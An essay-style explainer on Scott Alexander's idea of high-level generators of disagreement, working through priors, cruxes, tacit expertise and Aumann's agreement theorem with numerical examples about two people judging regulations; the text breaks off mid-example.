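# High-Level Generators of Disagreement: Why Some Disputes Outlast Shared Facts and Mutual Understanding

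## What a high-level generator of disagreement is

A high-level generator of disagreement is a broad presumption, value or habit of judgement that produces many of a person's specific positions and still divides people who share the facts and understand each other. The American psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander introduced the phrase in *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience*, a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, as a name for whatever keeps an argument going after the other sources of disagreement are gone. Philosophers already had a related idea in Robert Fogelin's "deep disagreement", a dispute over what people must take for granted before they can argue at all. Alexander's generators are a looser and more everyday concept.

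Suppose a libertarian, who wants the state to do as little as possible, and a supporter of a proposed regulation have both read everything about it. They accept the same studies and agree that, on balance, the studies favour the regulation. The libertarian admits to having no idea how this regulation would go wrong, but opposes it anyway, because many well-meant regulations have backfired and a country should therefore lean against solving its problems by regulating. The supporter knows the same history but doesn't draw that lesson from it. Another study would do little to settle the dispute, because they disagree about how far to trust a seemingly good case for a regulation, and each had a view on that before this one was proposed.

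### From shaming to generators

In 2008, the investor and essayist Paul Graham ranked the replies people make within an argument, from name-calling up to refuting the other side's central point. Alexander arrived at the idea of high-level generators by ranking the disagreements themselves, according to what the people in them are doing. He drew the ranking as a pyramid. Most of his examples involve gun control, so it is a convenient topic for explaining the levels.

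Social shaming is at the bottom of the pyramid. It tries to exclude an opponent from the people considered worth hearing. Alexander guessed that easily 90% of online discussion was of this kind, including long articles with many citations, because it relies on the social penalty for holding the wrong opinion rather than on the reasons given. He put "meta-debate", or debate about the debate, next to the pyramid as a sphinx. Examples are the claims that people who want gun control are just scared of guns, or that the senators who oppose it are in the pocket of the National Rifle Association. Such claims can be true, and they can help someone decide whether an opponent is worth the time, but they are about the arguers, so settling them doesn't settle the question about guns. "Gotchas" are a little above shaming. One example is the slogan that outlawing guns leaves only outlaws with guns. The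 slogan hints at a decent argument about whether a ban would disarm law-abiding people more than criminals, but a person who uses it is not usually offering to work out the numbers.

From there the pyramid has two columns. In the factual column, people first cite single facts (Britain has gun control and a quarter of the American murder rate), then single studies, such as those by the criminologist Gary Kleck, who finds that more guns mean less crime. Many other criminologists dispute his findings. At the top of this column is a good-faith survey of the evidence. Someone who has done one might conclude, to use Alexander's invented figures, that a gun control law would prevent 500 murders a year and stop 50 law-abiding owners from defending themselves.

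The other column is philosophical. "Isolated demands for rigour", standards that a person makes up on the spot and applies nowhere else, are near the bottom. Alexander thinks calling capital punishment "state-sanctioned murder" is an example, since by the same rule prison would be state-sanctioned kidnapping. Disputes over definitions, such as whether the Soviet Union was really communist, are higher. Clarifying comes next, such as asking whether an opponent of gun control also objects to waiting periods or to keeping guns from convicted felons. The top level is operationalizing, which means restating a dispute so that each part is a question with a checkable answer or an openly identified difference of values. "Gun control works" doesn't meet that standard, but "A buyback like Australia's would save hundreds of American lives a year" does, even if nobody yet knows whether it is true.

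Generators are at the top of the scheme, above both columns. A discussion can get only as high as the weaker of its two columns allows, and one person who argues at a low level brings everyone else down to it. Alexander thought that people who talk in private would avoid nearly all of the bottom part, and that intelligent, decent and philosophically trained people could avoid the middle, but that nobody avoids the top. He offered the scheme as a helpful way of thinking and said that plenty of arguments don't fit it.

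### What is left at the top

By Alexander's definition, people have reached a high-level generator of disagreement when they understand exactly what is in dispute and agree on what all the evidence shows, but still disagree for vague reasons that are hard to define. The libertarian is one of his four examples. Another is a gun owner who feels that an armed population has some control over its own destiny, while a disarmed one can only hope that the government treats it well. A third person always opposes aggressive war. They grant that there are arguments for a particular war and that it might free people who are suffering terribly, but they have heard this before, have never seen it work out, and believe that every war strengthens the habit of solving things by force. The fourth concedes that capital punishment might reduce crime but still refuses to live in a society that kills people on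 purpose.

These four people are not doing the same kind of thing, and Alexander traced generators to five sources.

One such generator is concern about what an act signals. Even a just war might make war in general look more legitimate, and a study of whether that war freed anybody would not measure that effect. Another is the expectation that one's information or analysis is skewed. This is the libertarian's position, and it is hard to argue with because the libertarian can agree about every study and still discount them all. If earlier regulations also looked good on paper before they failed, then looking good on paper is weaker evidence that a new regulation will work.

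Some generators are vague, long-range predictions, for instance about whether a government could slide into tyranny or a society into anarchy over several generations. These are factual questions, but the answers come too late for anyone to use.

The fourth source is different moral systems, which may disagree, for example, about whether one may kill somebody for a greater good. Such disputes can look sharply different from factual ones. Alexander described this view, which he went on to challenge, in a July 2018 post on Slate Star Codex, using the example of foreign aid. Two people who both want to help poor countries may disagree about whether aid helps, and research could settle that. Their disagreement with someone who thinks a country should look after only its own citizens is about values. Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018)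 presents his alternative, that many opposed values are one rule of thumb that has hardened to different degrees in different people. On punishment, for example, one person works out which penalties best deter crime, another feels anger at a wrong, and a third thinks of justice as a balance that an unavenged crime upsets. At the far end are people who hold that wrongdoers must suffer whether or not their suffering prevents anything. Most people have a bit of each view, so Alexander concluded that value differences are real but not incomprehensible.

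The fifth source, which he called the most frustrating, is practical judgement in situations too chaotic to calculate. He called it *metis* and *phronesis*, Greek words that mean roughly know-how and practical wisdom, and remarked that it leads different people to different opinions. The same post on values gives a good example of why such judgement deserves to be taken seriously. Doctors once designed a fluid to feed patients intravenously when they could not digest food. The patients tended to develop a strange form of diabetes and die, and it took a lot of work to discover that the body needs chromium, which the fluid lacked but almost every ordinary diet provides. People who simply ate food were doing better than the best available model, even though they could not have justified their diet scientifically. But those patients couldn't eat, and the doctors kept improving the fluid until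 patients could survive on it, so a general distrust of explicit models would have been a mistake here, even though it was justified for the first version.

A generator can also be another large question. Many people's politics come from their religion, and two people who trace a political dispute back to their religious differences then have a bigger dispute to resolve.

### Telling a generator from a mistake

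Alexander's test is whether both sides agree that the matter is complicated enough for a reasonable person, with reasonable generators, to come down on the other side. Ignorance is resolved at the earlier levels, when someone supplies the missing fact, and verbal confusion ends once people say what they mean by their words. Bias is harder to separate from generators, but Alexander insisted that generators aren't biases in the sense of mistakes. He described them as the strategies everybody uses to navigate uncertain situations. On stubbornness, he wrote that if all the evidence favours one side and no sane set of presumptions could lead anyone to the other, the opponent "might just be an idiot", unless the first side has missed something.

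In conversation, a high-level generator can be hard to tell from an insult or a bias. "We have different values" can sound like "you are a bad person", and "I'm going by a lot of similar cases" can sound like a preference for anecdotes over data. According to the Slate Star Codex essay, two people reach a generator, a difference neither can argue away, only after they have worked through the facts and definitions and each has found that the other knows as much and cares as much about doing right. This takes some trust, because a hostile listener can treat the admission of a generator as a confession of prejudice.

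The test's weak point is that a party to the dispute has to apply it. In Slate Star Codex's *Mental Mountains* (2019), Alexander wrote that most people who reject human-caused climate change are probably biased, although many of them are very smart and have read a lot about it. He added that they no doubt thought the same of him. From the outside, the climate sceptic and the libertarian in the regulation dispute both look informed, intelligent and unmoved. If Alexander treats the libertarian's view as reasonable and the sceptic's as biased, he does so because he thinks the evidence is mixed on regulation and lopsided on climate. But how lopsided the evidence is may be the very thing the two sides disagree about.

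People can also flatter themselves about why they disagree. Clever people hold some of their major opinions because they misremember one study or never came across one fact. Losing an argument on such a small point embarrasses them, and they are much more comfortable believing that their real reasons were deep and philosophical all along.

### Priors, likelihoods and cruxes

Alexander thinks of generators as priors, a term from Bayesian probability, the standard mathematics for revising beliefs in light of evidence. A 2021 example from his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea. A friend in a California suburb says she saw a coyote on her way to work, and her listener believes her, but the listener would not have believed her if she had said it was a polar bear.

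The *prior* is the probability the listener gives to the claim before hearing her. For illustration, make it 5% for a coyote on her route that morning and one in ten million for a polar bear. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence, here her saying so, if the claim is true or if it is false. Say there is a 50% chance that she would mention the animal if it had been there, since she might have missed it, and a 0.5% chance that she would mention it if it had not, through a mistake or a joke. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false: 50 divided by 0.5, or 100. The *posterior* is the probability afterwards, and the rule for getting it is short:

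posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the coyote, a likelihood ratio of 100 turns odds of 1 to 19 into 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%. For the polar bear, the same friend's report, with the same ratio, raises the probability only to about one in 100,000. The listener would be right to doubt her, even though she might be right about the bear. A libertarian with a strong enough prior against regulation responds to a promising study of a new regulation in much the same way.

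The other term is *crux*, a narrower question whose answer would change a person's mind on the main question. A double crux is a crux for both sides. The name comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques and built a procedure for finding such questions. If an opponent of gun control would support it on learning that it lowers crime, and a supporter would drop it on learning that it raises crime, they can discuss only crime. A crux can have several parts. The tutorial *training regime day 9 double crux* gives the example of someone who believes the sky is yellow because two historians of sky colour both said so, when neither alone would have been enough. Generators make poor cruxes for much the same reason. Alexander describes people forming them from hundreds of cases, so a single answer would seldom be enough to overturn one.

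### Three claims inside the idea

Alexander's account makes three separate claims, and someone could accept any one of them without the others.

The first is about order. Generators, he wrote, are probably why the disagreement arose in the first place, and many of the specific points are "kind of made-up justifications" that people add afterwards. A reader of the essay who posts as "onyomi" had felt revulsion at arbitrary authority and social bullying since childhood, and as an adult saw the same qualities in much of what states do. Over the years onyomi accumulated examples and data in favour of small government ("of course, I was looking for them"), and a contrary study would be unlikely to shake the underlying conviction. Another reader, commenting under *Mental Mountains*, described climate sceptics who retreat through a series of positions: the warming is real but exaggerated; its cause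 is unsettled; if humans are the cause, policing rich countries won't fix it; and if it would, the world government required would be worse than the warming. The last objection may well have come first. *Four Types of Disagreement* suggests that people often present a difference of values as a factual one because arguing about something objective feels more comfortable than admitting that they care about different things.

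All of this is testimony and anecdote. People who adopted their party's positions and put together an outlook later might well tell the same stories about themselves. Onyomi's account also fits badly with the idea that generators are summaries of experience. If Onyomi had the feeling first and then looked for cases to support it, the cases are much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

The second claim is that generators are hard to put into words. The best illustration is Alexander's account, in Slate Star Codex's *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), of arguing with a friend about whether the past few years should have taught people to trust science more or less. He concluded that they basically agreed about when to trust it, but that any rules he could offer would be much worse than the intuitions behind them. If someone asked why prominent scientists who were wrong about social priming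 (the theory that subtle cues steer behaviour) couldn't also be wrong about homeopathy, he would have had to answer that he had "pretty-good-though-illegible intuitions" after years of looking into such things. An expert or a crank might say the same. Alexander tested his intuitions by going back to complicated cases after somebody had solved them and seeing how his intuitions did. That is possible in some parts of science but much harder for a belief about what gun ownership does to a nation's character.

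The third and strongest claim is that generators are "almost impossible to resolve even in principle". The essay is not consistent about this. Near the start, Alexander says only that such disagreements would take a lifetime of philosophical work to resolve. Near the end, he suggests that working through the evidence slightly weakens the generators themselves, though he calls this total conjecture. Someone sure that UFO stories are hoaxes will dismiss one friend's sighting, even if the friend can show singed grass and a strange piece of metal, but may start to wonder after ten or twenty such friends. In the same way, a libertarian who sees a hundred regulations succeed might doubt each success and still end up less hostile to regulation.

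If a generator is a prior, the conjecture follows from Bayes' theorem. Enough evidence will overturn any prior short of certainty, so the obstacle is gathering that evidence and having the patience to work through it. By 2021 Alexander was less hopeful, writing on Astral Codex Ten that some political zealots never change their minds and that more information can make them more certain. But he still suspected that an overwhelming amount of evidence, more than an ordinary person is likely to encounter, could shift their priors.

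That reasoning applies to the libertarian, and perhaps to the person who has never seen a war turn out as promised. It does not obviously apply to the opponent of capital punishment, who has already granted that executions might reduce crime. More studies finding that they do would not weaken that person's objection.

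## How past cases become a presumption that is hard to put into words

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander compared generators to priors built up from hundreds of cases, but he gave no numbers. Numbers help show how two honest people, such as the libertarian and the supporter of regulation, can reach very different views and keep them.

### Two people with a hundred regulations each

Suppose A has seen 100 regulations, of which 10 succeeded, and B has seen 100 different ones, of which 60 succeeded. Neither has anything else to go on, so each expects the next regulation to do about as well as the earlier ones did. A gives it a 10% chance of success and B gives it 60%. (A statistician who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would get 10.8% and 59.8%, which makes no practical difference.)

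Then both watch the same new regulation succeed. A has now seen 11 successes in 101 cases and B has seen 61, so A's estimate rises to 10.9% and B's to 60.4%. Both have updated sensibly, but the gap has shrunk by only half a percentage point.

If they go on to watch n new regulations together and agree on which ones succeeded, each adds the same number of successes to their record. Those successes cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from the other, which leaves:

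gap = (60 − 10) / (100 + n) = 0.5 × 100 / (100 + n)

The gap between A's and B's estimates is 25 percentage points after 100 shared cases and 5 points after 900. If half the new regulations succeed, for example, their estimates will be 30% and 55% after the first 100 cases, and 46% and 51% after all 900. At ten regulations a year, 900 cases would take 90 years.

They could do much better by pooling their original cases. Together they have seen 70 successes in 200 cases, so both would immediately move to an estimate of 35%. B wouldn't have to describe the regulations, because A needs only B's successes and total cases, and a reason to trust those numbers.

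In practice A rarely gets those numbers. B has probably forgotten the count and says something like "in my experience regulation mostly works", which could be based on five cases or five hundred. If A guesses that B has seen three successes in five, A's estimate rises only from 10% to 12.4%.

Or B may remember the numbers, but A may not believe them. If each gives the other's cases a tenth of the weight of their own, A moves to 14.5% and B to 55.5%, leaving a gap of 41 points. People do seem to discount in this direction. In *The tree of experience in the forest of information*, Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues (2008) found that people give the same information more weight when it comes from their own experience than when they observe it in others. Some discounting is reasonable, since B may misremember, or may call a regulation a success when A would not.

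A and B also have good reason to hesitate before settling on 35%. If both had drawn their cases at random from one pool with a 35% success rate, each would very probably have seen between 25 and 45 successes. Ten and 60 are too far outside that range to be luck. Perhaps A spent a career in an industry with bad rules and B worked in public health, or one of them heard mostly about failures, or they mean different things by "success". To find out, they would need to know how each came across their cases, which people are even less likely to remember than the cases themselves.

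### What memory throws away

A needed only the tally to update from 10 successes in 100 to 11 in 101, and didn't have to recall any individual regulation. A person can fold each case into an overall impression, forget the case, and still predict the next one as well as someone who kept a record of all hundred. The forgetting becomes a problem only when someone asks for reasons, because A then has just an impression and three or four vivid stories, which B rightly finds unconvincing.

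At that point A may start offering reasons that aren't the real ones. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described how some people responded to his ideas about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, by saying that he didn't have a PhD. He doubted that this was why they disagreed, because nobody had raised it when he wrote about human reasoning. He guessed that they matched the idea to something like "science fiction" or "end-of-the-world cult", rejected it immediately, and looked for a justification only when someone asked for one. By a "true" reason he meant whatever caused the initial rejection, even if the person could give a better reason.

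If Yudkowsky was right, answering the reason people give for rejecting an idea will do little to change their minds. His example was Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines out of individual molecules. People told Drexler to come back with technical details or a PhD. He spent six years working out the details and got a PhD for them, and Yudkowsky never heard of any of those people changing their minds. Yudkowsky was explaining why others had turned down him and Drexler, a fellow enthusiast, so he had a stake in the answer. It is also reasonable to ask whether qualified people have checked a strange claim.

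The first commenter on *Is That Your True Rejection?* made that point and added that there need not be a single true objection, because many factors can add up to an estimate. This fits A better than Yudkowsky's picture of one decisive moment. No single one of the 90 failures turned A against regulation. If B proved that the failure A likes to talk about was really a success, A's estimate would rise from 10% to 11%.

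Yudkowsky expected that when two careful people still disagree after a first exchange, the real sources are hard to communicate or hard to expose. Some are innocent, such as specialised knowledge, patterns a person has learned to recognise, or attitudes absorbed from a profession. Others are embarrassing, such as pride or an emotional commitment to one answer. He thought it was fair to ask an opponent about the innocent sources but better to leave the embarrassing ones to the opponent's conscience, since public psychoanalysis quickly ruins a conversation. But A can't easily tell which kind of source A's own presumption comes from.

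### Knowing more than one can say

A's trouble is common, and in other settings nobody thinks less of a person for it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." He argued that this happens because people attend to one thing while relying on many others. Cyclists, for example, attend to riding and rely on dozens of small muscle movements, which most of them could not list and some would describe wrongly. They would ride worse if they concentrated on the movements.

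Recognising a face works the same way. When Polanyi was writing, British police had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 features, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice Gold and recognised him only when he saw a film of Gold walking about.

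An experiment that Polanyi cites is closer to A's position. Psychologists briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon learned from these cases to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones.

Polanyi also thought that people could make some of this knowledge explicit by attending to the details. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had taken opposite views of intuition, describes nurses who could tell that a premature or sick newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers then stopped asking them for general reasons and went through specific incidents with them. This uncovered a set of cues, some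 of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and helped to create a training programme for new nurses. Asking A about particular regulations might likewise uncover more than asking why A distrusts regulation, if A can still remember them.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott also uses *metis*, one of Alexander's Greek words for practical judgement, to mean skills that people learn by practice and can't get from a manual. He thought it mattered most in situations that are broadly similar but never identical. Even an experienced ship's captain hands over to a local pilot near a large port, because the pilot knows its currents, sandbars and traffic. Much of that knowledge would be useless in another port. A's presumption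 may be limited in the same way. Someone who has watched mining rules for thirty years could be excellent at judging the next one but no better than anyone else at judging a rule on data privacy.

Scott judges metis by whether it works. Long before vaccination, people in India, China, the Middle East and Europe protected themselves from smallpox by scratching material from an earlier mild case into the skin. The treatment killed 1% to 3% of the people who received it, while an epidemic killed one or two in six. Nobody knew why the treatment worked, and Scott concedes that this made false inferences more likely, but people could see who survived.

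### When such judgement deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Fire commanders meet both conditions. In Klein's research, they usually considered only one plan, which came to mind because the fire resembled others they had dealt with. They imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share price would already have changed the price.

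Repeating this exercise across occupations gives mixed results. In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein cite, the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses and physicians were on both lists because they are good at some parts of their work and not at others. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

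People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and many of them did develop it. Similarly, voters who are sure that regulators are useless may cut the inspectors' budget and so cause the rules to fail, which would seem to confirm their view.

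The person who has the intuition can't see any of this. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. He and Klein agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. It is better to ask what the person was judging and how often they found out that they were wrong.

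Most political generators do poorly on those questions. War is no exception, although Kahneman and Klein class it with poker, as an activity in which good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success, and Scott lists it among the skills that depend on metis. Both are describing how to fight a war, where a commander makes many decisions and often learns within days how the enemy has responded. Someone who has "never seen it pan out" is judging whether to start a war, which is a different skill. A person lives through only a few such decisions, the results take decades to appear, and nobody sees the same country without the war.

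Regulation is somewhere in between. An official who writes safety rules for one industry and sees its accident figures every year may develop skill, while a newspaper reader with opinions about regulation in general gets feedback that is late, sparse and hard to interpret.

The reader's cases are also a biased sample. The news covers a factory that closes after a new rule, but not a building that a fire code kept from burning down. Suppose 60% of regulations succeed, but a failure is 13.5 times as likely to reach A as a success. A will then count 10 successes in every 100 cases, even while judging each case correctly. Another 900 cases from the same sources would leave A's estimate at 10% and make A more certain of it. B could have the opposite bias, for instance from working at an agency that advertises its successes. The libertarian reader onyomi, who admitted to looking for examples against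 big government, filtered cases in this way.

Even an unfiltered personal record misleads in predictable ways. *The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice* reports that people who learn the odds by sampling outcomes in experiments often underestimate rare events and give recent outcomes more weight than earlier ones. If a type of rule leads to disaster once in a hundred times, someone who has seen 50 such rules has about a 60% chance of never having seen the disaster.

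People sometimes learn more from experience than from being told. Hertwig (2018) reviews experiments by Hogarth and Soyer in which people who learned about probability problems from experience gave better answers than people who read a description of them. *Subjective integration of probabilistic information from experience and description* recounts another experiment, in which Newell and Rakow told people that a fair die had four black faces and two white ones and asked them to predict each roll. The best strategy is to say black every time, and people who saw the result after each guess came closer to it than people who didn't, although both groups already knew the odds. Watching helped because a die is regular and shows its result at once, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions require.

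Long-range political forecasts are the worst case. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein thought the task itself was impossible. They argued that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how. A gun owner who believes that disarming people leads to tyranny over several generations has had no feedback on that belief, so calling it practical wisdom gives it too much credit. The same is true of anyone who is sure that tyranny won't come.

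Where cues are weak but not absent, simple formulas often do better than expert judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. Formulas do better partly because they are consistent, while a person may judge the same case differently on different days. A and B would therefore do well to replace their impressions with a proper list of regulations and outcomes. But a formula needs a large set of similar cases and an agreed measure of success, and both are seldom available in politics.

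### Distrusting a good argument

Sometimes the past cases behind a presumption are arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, posted in January 2013 and later reprinted on Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world. Alexander was young and thought Velikovsky was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so convincing that he couldn't believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky.

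This went on for several more rounds. It ended when he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and whose theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both Atlantis sinking and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since at least some of these theories had to be false and all of them seemed practically proven, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history. He decided to keep believing the professors even when he agreed that a brilliant new theory made complete sense.

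He called this the correct Bayesian action, and the coyote calculation shows why. Suppose people can find a convincing argument for 90% of true claims in some field and for 80% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 80, or 1.125. Someone who gives a claim a 10% chance and then hears a convincing argument for it should raise that only to about 11%. Ten such arguments would raise it to about 27%, but only if they were independent, which they won't be if they all come from the same clever advocate.

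The answer depends almost entirely on the second figure, the share of false claims for which people can find convincing arguments. If that share were only 9%, the same argument would raise a 10% belief to 53%. So two people can find the same argument convincing, see no flaw in it, and end up at 11% and 53%. They disagree about how often good arguments have misled people like them, which each learned from cases they may no longer remember. The libertarian who can't say how a regulation will go wrong is judging the case for it in the same way.

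Alexander thought this also helped to explain how professions differ. He once heard someone complain both that doctors ignore the latest exciting studies and that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. The second complaint is a good reason for doctors to wait for repeated trials and reviews. At the other extreme, he speculated that many terrorists were engineers because clever engineers had never lost out by believing an argument, and so had never learned to distrust arguments. His only evidence for this explanation was a study, which he recalled without naming, that found terrorists to be disproportionately well-off and college-educated.

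The objection to the rule is that it can protect any belief. Anyone who assumes that false claims nearly always come with convincing arguments never has to accept such an argument, whether they believe in evolution or astrology. Alexander saw the problem, and noted that people who grow up in the right circles find it "weird" to hear that astrology doesn't work. People can also easily apply the rule only to their opponents, forgetting that clever arguments for their own views can mislead too.

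He replied by limiting the rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about, and he trusted his own reasoning nearly everywhere else. He was glad that some people never learn this helplessness. He thought they were more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but were also the only people who could discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong and make others willing to consider it. For everyone else, he thought the reluctance was a useful "social safety valve".

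The limits work well for Alexander, who is an unusually good judge of arguments and knows roughly where his judgement fails. They help other people much less, because he also thought that the average uneducated person should not trust their own reasoning at all, and that nearly everyone is almost always better off not acting on an idea just because the argument for it seems good. Someone from a family of astrologers who follows this advice will go on believing in astrology.

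The arithmetic sets a better limit, because the figures of 90% and 80% describe how easily people can make a claim sound convincing. They give no reason to ignore evidence that is harder to produce for a false claim, such as an astrologer's predictions failing repeatedly in a fair test. A cautious person can discount clever arguments on both sides and still change their mind when predictions fail, but Alexander's rule doesn't justify explaining away those failures.

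## Why shared evidence need not bring people together

A and B could have closed the gap between 10% and 60% by pooling their cases, but A didn't know B's tally and wouldn't have fully trusted it. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to make the tally unnecessary. Under his conditions, two people who merely know each other's estimates cannot keep disagreeing.

### Aumann's theorem

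Aumann assumed that both people revise their beliefs by the odds rule and start from a *common prior*, meaning that before either learned anything, they would have agreed on the probability of everything. He also assumed that their current estimates are *common knowledge*. Each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Under these conditions the two estimates must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

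A standard example shows how this can happen. A referee draws a number from 1 to 9 and asks Alice and Bob how likely it is to be 3 or 4. The referee tells Alice only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and tells Bob only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or equal to 9. Both know these rules. The number is 1.

Alice knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says one in three. This doesn't help Bob, because she would have said the same about 4–6. He knows that the number is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and says one in two. Alice can infer only that the number is no higher than 4, which she already knew, so she repeats one in three. Bob can now rule out 4, because if the referee had told Alice 4–6, Bob's answer would have left only 4, and she would have said she was certain. He is left with 1, 2 or 3 and moves to one in three.

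They agree without either of them saying what the referee told them. Bob learned from the fact that Alice didn't budge.

People can agree and still be wrong, though. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, Alice sees one and Bob sees the other, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Both will say 50% however many times they are asked, although they would know the answer if one of them mentioned heads or tails. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts it as an open question when the estimate that people agree on is roughly correct.

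Honest people with a common prior can reach approximate agreement in a conversation of reasonable length. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved this in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), though he had expected to find that agreement could take too long. Two people can bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much either of them knows. Getting within 10 percentage points nine times out of ten takes 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor, and each can be as short as two bits.

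The proof relies on the average of the squared estimate. This average rises as people learn, because their estimates tend to spread out towards 0 and 1, but it can't go above 1. Each message they exchange while they are still likely to be far apart raises it by at least δε², so they can exchange at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power needs more than 2^36,864 basic operations even when ε and δ are both a half, though he expected better methods to reduce this number.

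Real arguments do not go the way Aumann's theorem predicts. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice says 90%. Under Aumann's conditions, she should expect him to reply, on average, with 90%. If she expected him to end up lower after combining her estimate with his own evidence, she would already have lowered hers. Few people expect an opponent to move that far. Aaronson concluded that the assumption to question was the common prior, and that the length of the conversation was not the main obstacle to agreement.

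### Different starting points

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) also considered identical priors a problematic assumption. They observed that decision-makers often still disagree about a project after a thorough briefing on the relevant facts and a chance to deliberate together. The odds rule can explain this disagreement if the decision-makers started with different priors.

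Suppose A and B want to know whether a regulation has worked. Based on their past cases, A starts with a prior of 10% and B with a prior of 60%. They read the same study and agree that its result is four times as likely if the regulation worked as if it failed. A's odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 31%. B's rise from 3/2 to 6, a probability of 86%. The gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 55, even though they accept the same evidence and give it the same weight.

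The ratio of their odds hasn't changed at all, because the likelihood ratio multiplies both sides and cancels:

(B's odds × 4) / (A's odds × 4) = B's odds / A's odds = 13.5

The same thing happens with every further study on whose strength they agree.

| Studies, each with a ratio of 4 | A | B | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 50 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 31% | 86% | 55 | 13.5 |
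| 2 | 64% | 96% | 32 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 88% | 99% | 11 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 97% | 99.7% | 3 | 13.5 |

A and B end up close together only because all the evidence points the same way and pushes both towards certainty. A needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5 to reach B's starting point. If half the studies pointed each way with equal strength, they would cancel out, and A and B would still be at 10% and 60% after reading a thousand of them. Mixed evidence is common in politics, so this case is probably more realistic.

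### The long run

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result about unending shared evidence. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it with two people who start with different beliefs about a process and watch the same stream of data indefinitely. If neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, a condition called mutual *absolute continuity*, both can be certain that their forecasts of the entire future will become arbitrarily close.

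*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two people who start with different guesses and watch enough flips will come to agree about the next flip and about more complicated questions, such as whether more than half of the remaining flips will be heads. But someone who is certain that the coin is fair has ruled out every other bias, and so will still give the next flip a 50% chance of heads after seeing 900 heads in 1,000 flips.

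*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the theorem's condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem doesn't apply when each person considers possible something that the other rules out. It adds that, for a Bayesian, the theorem is about what people should expect rather than what will happen.

*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* shows that if two people's priors about an endless sequence of zeros and ones are drawn at random, under a very broad definition of random, the chance that their forecasts will ever merge is zero. Real people don't get their priors that way, since they grow up in the same world and share a great deal. But the result suggests that when people converge, they do so partly because of what they already shared, not just because they kept looking at the data.

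The theorem also doesn't specify how long agreement will take, which matters to A and B because they have 90 years to wait. And it concerns forecasts of the data, while A and B want to know about something for which the data are only evidence.

### Reading the same report differently

So far A and B have agreed about how strongly each piece of evidence counts, but suppose they disagree. Both start out 50% confident that a new policy worked, and the agency that runs it reports success. A thinks the agency is fairly reliable, with a 0.8 probability of reporting success if the policy worked and 0.2 if it failed. B thinks the agency promotes itself most when it is in trouble, and puts those probabilities at 0.3 and 0.6.

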